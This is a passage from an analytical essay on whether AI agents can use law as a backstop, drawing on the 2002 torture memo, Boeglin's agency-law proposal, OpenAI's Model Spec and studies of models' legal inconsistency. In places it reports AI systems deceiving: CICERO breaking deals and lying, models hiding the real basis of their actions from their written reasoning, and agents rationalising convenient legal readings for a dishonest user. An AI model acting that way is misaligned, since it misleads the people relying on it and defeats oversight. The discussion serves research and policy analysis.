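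The statute does not define "severe". The office supplied a definition in a memorandum of 1 August 2002, which Jay Bybee signed and John Yoo mainly drafted. It began with the respectable method of checking how Congress had used the same words elsewhere. It found "severe pain" in statutes on health benefits, which define a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms, including severe pain, bad enough that one could reasonably expect serious harm to an organ or bodily function without prompt treatment. From this the office concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of an injury grave enough to cause death, organ failure or impaired bodily function.

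The conclusion doesn't follow, because severe pain is a warning sign in the health statutes. A patient with appendicitis may be in severe pain well before any organ fails, which is why the law is written so that the hospital will see him. The statutes don't measure the pain of organ failure or imply that pain must reach that level to be severe.

The office handled the drafting history similarly. The Reagan administration had proposed to define torture as requiring "excruciating and agonizing" pain, and the next administration had proposed "severe" pain. The 2002 memorandum treated the two standards as the same in substance. The office also held that an interrogator committed torture only if inflicting such pain was his "precise objective", so he could argue that his objective was to get information.

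If a method broke the statute even on this reading, the opinion offered interrogators further protection from prosecution. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, necessity or self-defence could still justify the method. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that critics also attacked the opinion for suggesting that the president had broad power to ignore even a narrowly read law.

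The same day, the office told the CIA in *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (Justice Department, 2002) that the plan for interrogating Abu Zubaydah, which included waterboarding and the use of insects in a confinement box, did not violate the torture statute.

Nobody in this story ignored the law. The lawyers compared statutes, consulted drafting history and considered defences, which are ordinary professional techniques of the kind Llewellyn catalogued. A supervisor who checked only whether the opinion cited authorities and used recognised methods would have approved it. An AI agent trying to complete a task could write such an opinion in a few seconds, and write another if the first failed to persuade.

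### What the withdrawal proves

The memorandum's later history gives the defenders a reply. It leaked in June 2004, and on 30 December the Justice Department (2004) issued a new opinion that superseded it "in its entirety". The office now held that severe pain need not be excruciating or agonising, or match the pain of organ failure. It observed that in common usage "excruciating and agonizing" pain is worse than "severe" pain, which was already clear in 2002. A commentary in AlterNet's *A Change of Heart* (2005) called the new opinion fair-minded and said that the old one had "turned intellectual somersaults" to find loopholes.

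These critics could appeal to the word "severe" only because its meaning has limits. The same office, under the same president, found the earlier reading indefensible. The text was a constraint in the sense that some readings of it could be recognized as bad law, so it is an exaggeration to claim that a motivated reader can argue away all of an unclear rule's content.

But a backstop has to work before the act, and the new opinion came almost 29 months after the old one. For most of that time the memorandum was secret, so the public could not object to it. The correction also changed less than it seemed to. In the replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Justice Department, 2004), the office stated that it did not believe the new standard would change its earlier conclusions. The Sun Journal reported that the new opinion also did not address the earlier memorandum's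 claims about presidential power and legal defences. Daniel Levin, who wrote the new opinion, said there was no need to consider them because the president had directed US personnel not to engage in torture.

So the office replaced the definition but stood by the conclusions it had drawn from it. Perhaps some of the CIA's methods did fall within the unsettled part of the statute, or perhaps the office was again reading the statute too permissively. Either way, the statute did not stop the interrogations. It was clear enough for outsiders to discredit the office's reasoning once they could read it, but a backstop is supposed to do much more than that.

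### Good faith

The natural remedy is to require agents to read the law honestly. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to tell whether an agent is making "a good faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law" or merely producing a defence or rationalisation. Their standard requires both a sincere effort and a reasonable interpretation.

A test of sincerity alone would be too weak, because an agent that had learned to believe whatever suited its user would pass every time. The Los Angeles Times, in *New ’02 torture memo disclosed*, quoted a warning from the advice to the CIA that "an honest belief need not be reasonable", though a reasonable basis makes such a belief easier to establish. The belief was that the methods would not cause prolonged mental harm.

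The requirement of reasonableness does more, because it rules out the organ-failure definition, which the health statutes don't support. It doesn't decide between two reasonable readings, such as those of the price lists, so an agent could meet the requirement and still choose the convenient reading in every doubtful case. An auditor might detect this by comparing many answers. She could ask the agent about the price lists once on behalf of the firm that wants to copy them and once on behalf of the firm whose prices they list. If the agent's reading of the law changes with the client, the agent is rationalising, even if each answer is respectable by itself.

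The official inquiry into the 2002 memorandum shows how much harder it is to judge a single opinion. After investigating for about five years, the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility concluded in 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duties. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior official in the same department, declined to adopt those findings. He thought both men had shown poor judgment but had not committed misconduct. An AI agent may be easier to investigate than a lawyer, because an auditor can repeat a question with the facts changed. But Hernandez Delgado cites research in which models left the real basis for their actions out of their written reasoning.

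Developers also have to train good faith into an agent. They can reasonably treat it as part of the legal constraint rather than a separate safeguard, but it could fail along with the agent's honesty and fairness. If it fails, the agent can exploit every unclear rule. The worry about motivated readers is then one case of the worry that the backstop relies on a safeguard that has already failed.

Only that worry remains. A law that clearly classifies only some acts as lawful or unlawful still constrains an agent, and even a reader who wanted the forged certificate to be lawful would struggle to argue that it was. But the legal floor is recommended for agents whose values are bad, so pointing to the agent's good values cannot solve the problem of the price lists. The floor therefore works as a backstop only where the law is plain enough to bind an agent that would rather read it differently,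 unless its designers add a rule for doubtful cases that such an agent cannot argue its way around.

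## Two other places for law: as a guide to the whole task, or as one consideration under broader values

Most of what agents do, such as booking rooms and drafting bids, doesn't involve deciding whether to commit a crime, so a legal floor doesn't affect it. Some legal scholars think law should guide this work too. AI companies instead treat obeying the law as one of many requirements in the documents that describe how their models should behave, and they write the other requirements themselves.

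In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), Jack Boeglin, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for the larger role, in which law guides the whole task. He complains that earlier writers used law only to identify violations, and he wants it also to provide worked solutions that an AI system can copy. He co-wrote the survey by Kolt and colleagues, which describes law as a lower bound, so his article adds to the backstop view more than it opposes it.

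### What the coach would teach

In Boeglin's main example, a user asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night in May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race takes place there that day, and the best available room costs $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Both bookings are legal, so a legal floor doesn't help ChatGPT choose between them.

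Boeglin breaks the difficulty into four problems: keeping the agent under control, deciding whose interests it serves, working out what that person wants, and giving it some ethics. Lawyers have long dealt with all four in human agents. In the US law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent may do what he can reasonably infer his principal wants and take the incidental steps the job usually requires. If he should realise that an instruction has two possible meanings, he ordinarily has to ask before acting.

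By those standards, ChatGPT should probably ask whether the user is going to the race. An agent also owes loyalty to the principal, so ChatGPT shouldn't pick a worse room because the booking earns OpenAI a higher commission. ChatGPT isn't an agent in the legal sense, but Boeglin thinks developers can train it on an agent's duties anyway.

Boeglin also draws ideas for training from legal remedies. A court can order disgorgement, which takes away everything a wrongdoer gained, or punitive damages, which leave the wrongdoer worse off than if he had behaved. Meta trained an AI system called CICERO to be honest while playing the strategy game Diplomacy, but it still broke deals and made false statements while winning. Boeglin suggests that it might have stayed honest if winning by deception had earned no reward.

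Disgorgement is better than a fixed penalty for breaking the law, which a big enough contract outweighs. Disgorgement cuts the value of the forged certificate to zero however large the contract is, so an agent that expects an honest bid to earn the construction firm 1 million bids honestly. But the trainer can take away the reward only after detecting the violation and recognising it as one, which is easy enough for the forged certificate but not for the price lists.

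### Learning a vague standard

Many of the standards the coach teaches sound too vague to program, above all "reasonableness". Boeglin borrows an example from AI researchers in which a robot has to carry a box across an office and a valuable vase stands in the way. Nobody has mentioned the vase, so a robot that optimised only for speed would smash it. Contracts carry an implied term that the parties will act reasonably. If the robot's instructions carried the same term, it would have to go round the vase or move it.

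The word "reasonable" gives little guidance by itself, but Boeglin argues that courts have applied it so often that an AI system can learn it from decided cases, without a definition. The cases also show that reasonable conduct can differ from usual conduct. In 1932, for example, a US appeals court held that it was unreasonable for a tugboat to have no radio, even though radios were not yet widespread in the industry.

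That answers much of the worry that a vague standard has no content, but the tugboat case also shows a limit to learning from examples. An agent that had studied shipping practice before the judgment would have had little reason to think the law required a radio. The court judged the owner by a standard it announced after the fact.

Boeglin argues that lawyers agree about whether an act is legal much more than people agree about whether it is ethical, which should make law easier to learn. In support, he says that over 90 per cent of US district court decisions survive appeal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many points and may uphold a decision they wouldn't have made. He also claims there is mounting evidence that AI systems are already superhuman at predicting the outcomes of cases. But he credits the Supreme Court study he cites with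 only "some success", and he mentions other work that found AI systems inconsistent as judges.

### Whether unsettled law hurts the coach more

Boeglin accepts that law is not always determinate in advance, but he thinks his proposal can still work because the agent uses law only to guide its own conduct and doesn't settle disputes for anyone else. The agent therefore doesn't need a judge's skill or procedures. This is a fair point, since if the construction firm's agent copies the price lists, it hasn't ruled that copying is legal, and the rival can still sue.

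Unsettled law is less of a problem when law serves as a coach in everyday work than when it serves as a backstop, because mistakes do less harm. An agent that misjudges what is reasonable in a hotel booking costs the user some money or a taxi fare, and the user can correct it next time. The agent only has to make a booking that is comfortably reasonable, without knowing exactly where the limit is. An agent that uses law as a backstop has to decide whether the law permits acts that may do irreversible harm.

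An agent that uses law to guide its whole task, however, runs into unsettled law much more often than one that uses law only as a floor. Designers of a legal floor can choose murder, extortion and forgery and leave out vaguer duties. Boeglin can't leave those out, because good faith, loyalty and reasonable care are what he wants the agent to learn.

His advantage also disappears when the user is the source of the danger. The hotel guest will correct a bad booking, but the owner of the construction firm has no reason to correct an agent that reads the law in her favour. Asking her for clarification doesn't help either, since she can explain her instructions but can't settle what a statute means. If she is dishonest, the coach deals with the price lists no better than the backstop does, and may do worse because it has also taught the agent to be loyal to her.

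### When the law gives no answer

Law often permits several courses of action, and Boeglin suggests three ways for an agent to choose among them. The agent could look for moral guidance in the law, beyond what is strictly forbidden. It could switch to an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, though he points out that no such theory is generally accepted. Or it could leave the choice to a human, usually its principal.

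He illustrates the search for moral guidance with the US ban on sexual images of people under 18. Courts need an exact age to decide cases, but the public might take the ban to mean that sexual images of young people are wrong. An agent that drew this lesson could refuse to make such images of someone who had just turned 18, although the law allows it. Law can thus discourage some lawful but awful conduct without relying on the developer's own values.

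The method works less well when an agent could draw more than one lesson from the law. An agent might infer from laws on trade secrets that businesses deserve to keep their data private, and from competition law that prices should be easy to compare. These lessons support different answers about the price lists. Hernandez Delgado raised this difficulty about the spirit of the law, and Boeglin's proposal doesn't remove it.

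Leaving the choice to the principal gives a clearer, though not generous, answer to what the agent should do about the rival's mistake over the closing date. Boeglin notes that a lawyer may raise moral considerations when advising a client, but can't argue in court for a position that would benefit society and harm the client. An agent that followed this model might tell the owner that the rival had the wrong date, and would then do as she wished. A legal floor alone would allow the agent either to warn the rival or to stay silent, but the duty of loyalty favours silence.

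Boeglin would worry more about these gaps if AI systems acted independently, but he expects most of them to act for a person or a company, and law offers plenty of guidance on that relationship. That guidance helps little in the cases that motivate the backstop. The criminals who extorted Kendall were the agent's principals. If the agent had taken its ethics from them wherever the law was silent, it would have compiled the file on him without objection. Developers can add rules stricter than the law, and Boeglin encourages them to. Hate speech is generally legal in the United States, for example, but a developer may forbid its models to produce it.

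Boeglin departs further from the backstop when he answers the complaint that there are too many laws to obey. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and he suggests that an agent could concentrate on those that carry meaningful sanctions and that the authorities regularly enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues choose laws by their importance, and worry most about officials whom nobody can hold liable. In their prison example, nobody is liable when an AI warden withholds a prisoner's medicine, so an agent that chose laws by enforcement might give the prisoner's rights little weight. Boeglin can't want this result, since he criticises the legal scholar Bryan Casey for expecting robots simply to minimise liability, so his suggestion would need an exception for government.

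### The legal rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a rule on obeying the law since the first version in May 2024. Under that version, the assistant "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The blogger thezvi objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that US law doesn't go that far.

OpenAI narrowed the rule in February 2025. thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the rule kept the heading "Comply with applicable laws" but now addressed the assistant's own conduct. OpenAI also made it a platform rule, then the highest level of authority.

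According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "Root" in September 2025. The order of authority became root, system, developer, user and guideline, and no developer or user can override a root-level rule. OpenAI revised the document again in October and December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. Its summaries of these updates mention no change to the legal rule, though each also refers to smaller edits.

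OpenAI's approach resembles a legal floor in that a top-level rule is firmer than a consideration the model weighs against others. But the company has also put rules of its own at that level. In October 2025 it added a root-level section that discourages its models from making users isolated or emotionally dependent on them, though a human friend could make someone isolated or dependent without breaking any law.

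OpenAI also cares about law partly to protect itself. The February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed three aims: useful models, the prevention of serious harm, and keeping OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it "from legal and reputational harm". The last aim gives the company good reason to stop its models from breaking the law, especially where someone might sue or blame it. Defenders of law-following AI want models to follow the law even if nobody could sue.

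In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. The construction firm's agent therefore couldn't justify warning the rival just by appealing to the good of humanity.

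By itself, the instruction "Comply with applicable laws" doesn't explain how to interpret an unsettled statute and makes no exception for an unjust one. The word "applicable" is also unclear, because few laws literally apply to the model. OpenAI presumably means the laws that would bind a human who did the same thing, as O'Keefe and colleagues do, or the laws that bind the company and its users.

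Boeglin thinks the remedy for unjust law is to reform it for everyone rather than give AI systems separate rules. But he worries that AI systems might absorb the values of countries that practise discrimination.

OpenAI's rules for agents, added in September 2025, closely resemble Boeglin's coaching. The company compares an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement. It also wants agents to disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. The agreed scope is much like what lawyers call an agent's authority. The practical difference is that Boeglin can turn to a large body of decided cases when the scope is unclear.

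These rules mostly protect the user. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. Copying the price lists deletes nothing and stays within the scope that the construction firm agreed to, so the rules for agents don't prohibit it. OpenAI doesn't claim that the rules cover everything, and calls the document "just one component" of its safety strategy.

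### Human rights as a source of values

Anthropic used law differently in the constitution it published in May 2023, a written set of principles for training its Claude models. It took many of the principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so a legal text served as a source of values for the model and not just as a list of acts to refuse.

Boeglin thinks the Declaration is too incomplete for this purpose. Nearly all countries accept its bans on slavery, torture and arbitrary arrest, but few everyday dilemmas involve these bans. Countries agree less about rights to healthcare or housing. Human rights law also mainly concerns what states owe to individuals, which makes it an awkward guide for a private company's assistant. These are good reasons not to use human rights as the whole of an agent's ethics, but weaker reasons not to use them as a minimum, since a ban on torture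 is worth having even if it rarely comes up.

His criticism concerns the 2023 text. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026. Kolt and colleagues cite both and find that the choice of principles in such documents is often opaque.

### Which differences are real

The bridge case shows where the backstop view, Boeglin's proposal and OpenAI's rules part ways.

| Act | Legal backstop | Boeglin's coach | OpenAI's Model Spec |
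|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly illegal: forging the certificate | Refuse, however large the gain | Refuse | Refuse; no developer or user can override the rule |
| Unsettled: copying the price lists | No agreed general rule; some legal risk is acceptable | Reason from decided cases, consult a lawyer if truly uncertain, accept some legal risk | The instruction to comply doesn't settle it; stay within the agreed scope and prefer reversible steps |
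| Lawful but harmful: silence about the closing date | Leave it to other standards | Perhaps raise it with the owner, then follow her wishes | Follow the user's wishes unless another higher-level rule forbids it |

The disagreement about the forged certificate is only about wording. The agent should refuse whether the ban on forgery is described as a side constraint, a lesson from criminal law or a root-level rule. The supposed contrast between an umpire and a coach does not hold here either, since Boeglin, like O'Keefe and colleagues, wants the agent to avoid blackmail and hacking.

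The difference over the price lists is smaller than the table suggests. Boeglin gives the agent more material to reason with, which should help if the question is hard but a careful reading of the cases would answer it. If the courts are split and both readings are defensible, his agent is in much the same position as the others.

The views differ most about the closing date. Defenders of the backstop deliberately leave room for a kinder standard. Boeglin fills part of that room with duties to the principal, and OpenAI fills it with instructions from the company, the developer and the user. On either approach, the agent is likely to warn the rival if its owner is decent and keep quiet if its owner is ruthless, unless the developer has written a rule against keeping quiet.

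They also differ in who can change the standard. When OpenAI weakened its legal rule by removing "promote" and "facilitate", it didn't need a legislature's consent. A developer can't rewrite the law of forgery that way, which is a partial advantage of tying an agent's conduct to law. But if the developer alone chooses which laws belong in a legal floor, or which legal duties the coach teaches, it can still weaken the standard by leaving a law out.

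## How much law is unsettled where the floor has to hold

The case for a legal backstop assumes that the core of the law is settled enough for an agent to act on, and that this core covers most of the gravest harms. Legal theorists have debated for most of a century how much law is settled, but few have asked whether the settled part covers those harms.

### Radical and moderate indeterminacy

In the 1970s and 1980s, American academics known as critical legal scholars took rule-scepticism further than Llewellyn had. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, sums up their claim that existing statutes, regulations and court decisions let a judge justify any result she wants in any case. One of their methods was to pair each rule with a counterrule. Duncan Kennedy, a leading member, gave an example from contract law. Courts won't enforce a change to a contract that adds to one side's obligations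 and gives that side nothing in return, but a judge can avoid this rule by finding that the parties implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one.

In Solum's reply, the law is determinate in a case if only one result fits the legal materials, indeterminate if every imaginable result fits, and underdeterminate if some results fit and others don't. The radical claim is that every case is indeterminate, so a single easy case refutes it. Solum's example is that the opening paragraph of his own article plainly did not slander the novelist Gore Vidal.

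On these definitions, the construction firm's choice of how to win the contract is underdeterminate, because the law rules out some methods but not others. The law can still serve as a backstop there if the worst acts are among those it rules out. But the law is indeterminate on the narrower question of whether an agent may copy the price lists, because both yes and no fit the legal materials.

Solum accepts that weaker claims may be true, including the claim that important cases are indeterminate, but he thinks they do little to support the critics' attack on the rule of law. They would be a much bigger problem for a legal backstop, which depends on the law being clear in the cases that matter most.

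Other moderates argued from the number of easy cases. Ken Kress, an American legal philosopher, argued in 1989 that easy cases are so common that the law can be only moderately indeterminate. Schauer's 1985 article "Easy Cases" pointed to constitutional questions that nobody bothers to litigate. For example, the US Constitution gives each state two senators, and no state goes to court to claim a third.

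Leiter (2024), in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis*, defends the legal realists by limiting their claim of indeterminacy mostly to appellate cases. On his account, the law is indeterminate where equally legitimate ways of interpreting the same sources conflict, and a way of interpreting is legitimate if lawyers and judges in fact accept it. This helps developers of law-following agents, because they can find out what lawyers accept. But it also makes the settled core depend on the habits of a profession. The 2002 torture memorandum showed that a small office working in secret can, for a while, accept a reading that most of the profession would reject.

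### Why courts see the hardest cases

Llewellyn and the critical scholars drew much of their evidence from appellate opinions, which are an unrepresentative sample of legal questions. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in a 1984 model of which disputes go to trial. Suppose the rival bidder sues the construction firm for 100,000 over the price lists, and a trial would cost each side 15,000. The rival puts its chance of winning at p, and the firm puts the rival's chance at q. The rival won't settle for less than 100,000p − 15,000, and the firm won't pay more than 100,000q + 15,000, so they go to trial only if p − q is greater than 0.3.

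If the firm had forged the certificate, both sides' lawyers would put the rival's chance of winning at around 95 per cent, and the two sides would settle. In the dispute over the price lists, the rival's lawyer might put it at 70 per cent and the firm's lawyer at 35, so the case would go to court. Lawyers rarely disagree that much when the law and the facts are clear, so trials overrepresent doubtful cases, and appeals probably do so even more.

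Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, estimate that three-judge federal appeals panels have issued about 13,000 split decisions since 1950, excluding very short and very long opinions and disputes under state law. That is fewer than 200 a year, from courts that now receive about 40,000 appeals a year. Most disputes never reach an appeals court, and most conduct never causes a dispute.

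A lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence that the law is clear where nobody can sue, as with many of the rules that the Office of Legal Counsel interprets. Some of those rules are clear, but the number of lawsuits doesn't help to identify which. Rules like these would govern much of the work of government agents.

The selection effect can also work against the defenders. Suppose the construction firm's agent finds 100 ways to improve the bid that aren't plainly illegal, and the law is unsettled on five of them. If all 100 payoffs are drawn at random from the same range, the best option is unsettled 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose the clearly lawful options are worth anything up to 1 million and the unsettled ones anything up to 2 million, with every value in each range equally likely. The best option is then unsettled about 97 per cent of the time.

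The difference comes from profitability, since a wider search wouldn't favour unsettled acts if they were no more profitable than lawful ones. But they may well be more profitable, because cautious competitors avoid them and leave the profit available. Many also resemble acts that the law forbids because they are a lucrative way of hurting somebody. So the fact that most ordinary conduct is clearly lawful or clearly unlawful is reassuring about an agent that books hotel rooms, but much less so about one that searches hard for an advantage.

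### Whether an agent can tell what is settled

Language models may disagree about what a rule requires even if lawyers agree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules and asked five open language models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of them.

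He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. In one, they told all five models to interpret the most disputed rules using the same one of 12 strategies, based mostly on canons of construction. Disagreement was usually highest, or nearly so, when the models had no such instruction. But how much the strategies helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity. Someone also has to choose which of Llewellyn's opposing canons all the models will use, and that choice can decide the case.

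The other remedy, rewriting the rules, worked better. He and colleagues used a language model to reword five disputed rules, and had another model apply each version under all 12 strategies. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the 12 strategies that lead to a given verdict. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when all 12 strategies lead to the same verdict, about 0.41 for an 11-to-1 split, and 1 for an even split.

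| Original rule (shortened) | Entropy | Reworded rule (shortened) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
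| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these rewrites, but the top three turn a duty to do something into a ban. A soup recipe, for example, fails a rule that requires discouraging torture but satisfies a rule against promoting it. The reworded rule is therefore easier to apply partly because it requires less. A developer can also reword its own principles but not a statute.

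These results probably overstate how much readers would disagree about theft or murder, because the principles are far vaguer than most criminal offences and there are no decided cases to explain them.

An agent also has to notice when the law is unsettled, and the consistency of its own answers is a poor guide. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme turned 500 of the split appeals decisions into short questions that presented each side's arguments as equally strong, and put each question to three models 20 times. Gemini 1.5 changed its answer at least once on 50.4 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Claude 3.5 on 10.6 per cent. Claude usually gave the same answer all 20 times, even though one judge in three had dissented in each case, and its answers matched the court's decision only about 53 per cent of the time. Hart's warning about the judge who doesn't notice that a case is unsettled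 applies here.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, a question from a real insurance dispute. The model gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, with nine versions of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once. Some versions contained confusing double negatives, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond the basic stages, so current systems should do better. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which used human rights cases and small open models, rewording the question changed the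 verdict between 13.8 and 23.3 per cent of the time.

Some of this doubt may reflect poor reading rather than a gap in the law. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps in contracts are rarer than scholars suppose, and suggest that the method might also help with statutes.

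I expect statutes to be harder. Each hidden term had a right answer because the parties had agreed on one and written it down. Arbel and Hoffman exclude from their claim cases where the parties deliberately left a disagreement unresolved, which legislators often do. As He and colleagues point out, ambiguous wording helps a bill pass because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. The models were also right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual term, and searching for an advantage tends to lead to unusual situations.

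Clear rules can also work less well when an agent must apply many at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. The models judged 500 conversations against each rule separately and against all the rules together. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when given all 57 rules.

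Between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, produced significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the differences were towards finding fewer violations. The affected rules included one on staying within an agreed scope and another on trying to prevent imminent harm.

Liao and colleagues also report that a model's verdict on the whole set of rules conflicted with its verdicts on the individual rules in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of that increase is expected, because each extra rule is another chance for error. If a model wrongly reports a violation 2 per cent of the time when it checks one rule, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false violation in 68 per cent of conversations when it checks 57. This doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules,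 which is more worrying for an agent that has to obey a legal code with thousands of provisions.

An agent that looks up the law could get even a settled question wrong if somebody has tampered with its sources. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on how European Union laws repeal, correct and extend one another, and altered details such as effective dates in the documents it supplied. The models tended to follow the altered documents over what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

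### Murder, theft and extortion

Much of the law on the gravest crimes is settled, and that part plainly covers the killing of Senator Stephens and the threats to Kendall. The doubts are mostly about who else is responsible and about new ways of taking money.

*Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law* singles out the legal scholar Mark Kelman's statement of the sceptical case as particularly vigorous. Kelman argued that guilt often depends on how much of the story a court considers. A driver who has an epileptic fit and kills a pedestrian does nothing voluntary at that moment, but if the court looks back an hour, it sees that he knew about his condition and chose to drive. An agent that compiles a file on Kendall may likewise be only collecting data that brokers sell openly, or it may be taking part in extortion, depending on how much the court considers.

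Courts deal with this partly by asking what the helper knew. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court held that the owner of a telephone answering service hadn't joined a conspiracy merely by serving customers he knew were prostitutes. The court suggested that knowledge might be enough if the crime were more serious. An agent that knew about the plan to extort Kendall would therefore be in a much worse legal position than one asked only for a file. This gives dishonest users a reason to split up the job.

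What counts as theft or fraud is less clear when software controls the money. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, pushed up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency exchange, and used his inflated holdings as collateral to withdraw about $110 million. He said publicly that this was a legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but the trial judge threw out the convictions in 2025, partly because prosecutors hadn't proved that he told the exchange anything false. An AI agent told to make as much money as possible could easily find a similar strategy.

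Kolt and colleagues quote a passage from the California and New York statutes on advanced AI that covers conduct that "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human committed it. Their quotation leaves out that California's SB 53 also lists cyberattacks and requires the conduct to take place without meaningful human oversight. The passage is part of a definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act makes large developers plan for such risks but doesn't require AI systems to refuse to commit these crimes. The list is good evidence that the crimes legislators fear most are mostly well defined, but it leaves out abuses of constitutional power.

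### Access "without authorization"

Hacking is the crime a computer agent could most easily commit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court heard the case of a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. The government argued that he exceeded his authorised access by using it for an improper purpose.

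The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access when, whatever his motive, he takes information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. On the government's reading, an employee who broke company policy by reading the news on a work computer might have committed a crime. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close it or whether a contract or policy can too.

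Whether the agent commits this offence by taking the price lists depends on how the rival protects them. If it guesses an employee's password to get them, it breaks the law. If the lists are on a public page, it probably doesn't commit the offence, at least in the western states. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a company copied public profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. In 2022 a federal appeals court concluded, at an early stage, that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't cover pages open to everyone. Later that year, though, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The agent might therefore breach a contract without committing a crime, and whether it must refuse depends on whether the floor includes contract law.

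Suppose instead that only registered customers can see the prices, and one of them lends the construction firm its password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company broke the Act by logging in to Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. It is unclear how much of that ruling survives *Van Buren*, since a letter isn't a technical barrier. Agents often work through their users' accounts, so they are likely to face this question often.

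A court can also make the law clearer by permitting more, which doesn't raise the floor. *Van Buren* settled part of the question of what counts as hacking in this way. An agent can now be more confident that selling information from a database it may lawfully use isn't hacking, although laws on bribery or privacy may still forbid the sale.

The hacking example gives some support to the claim that the gravest harms fall within the law's settled core. The disputed cases mostly involve public web pages, shared passwords and workplace policies. Breaking into a hospital's network or taking control of a campaign bus is illegal on every reading of the Act.

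### Reasonable care

Many disasters are accidents, which the law mostly handles through negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an extra inspection of the town's bridge costs 20,000 and a collapse would cost 10 million. If the inspection would remove a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse, it is worth 10,000 and the firm may skip it. If it would remove a 0.3 per cent chance, it is worth 30,000 and skipping it is negligent.

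The formula is precise, but perhaps nobody knows which probability is right, and a jury will decide only after the bridge has fallen. Negligence therefore fits poorly into a floor that requires an agent to classify acts as legal or illegal in advance. Doubt about negligence is less serious than doubt about hacking, because an agent can usually avoid the problem by taking more care than the law might require. Here, the extra inspection costs 20,000 and is lawful whether or not the law requires it.

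### A contested transfer of power

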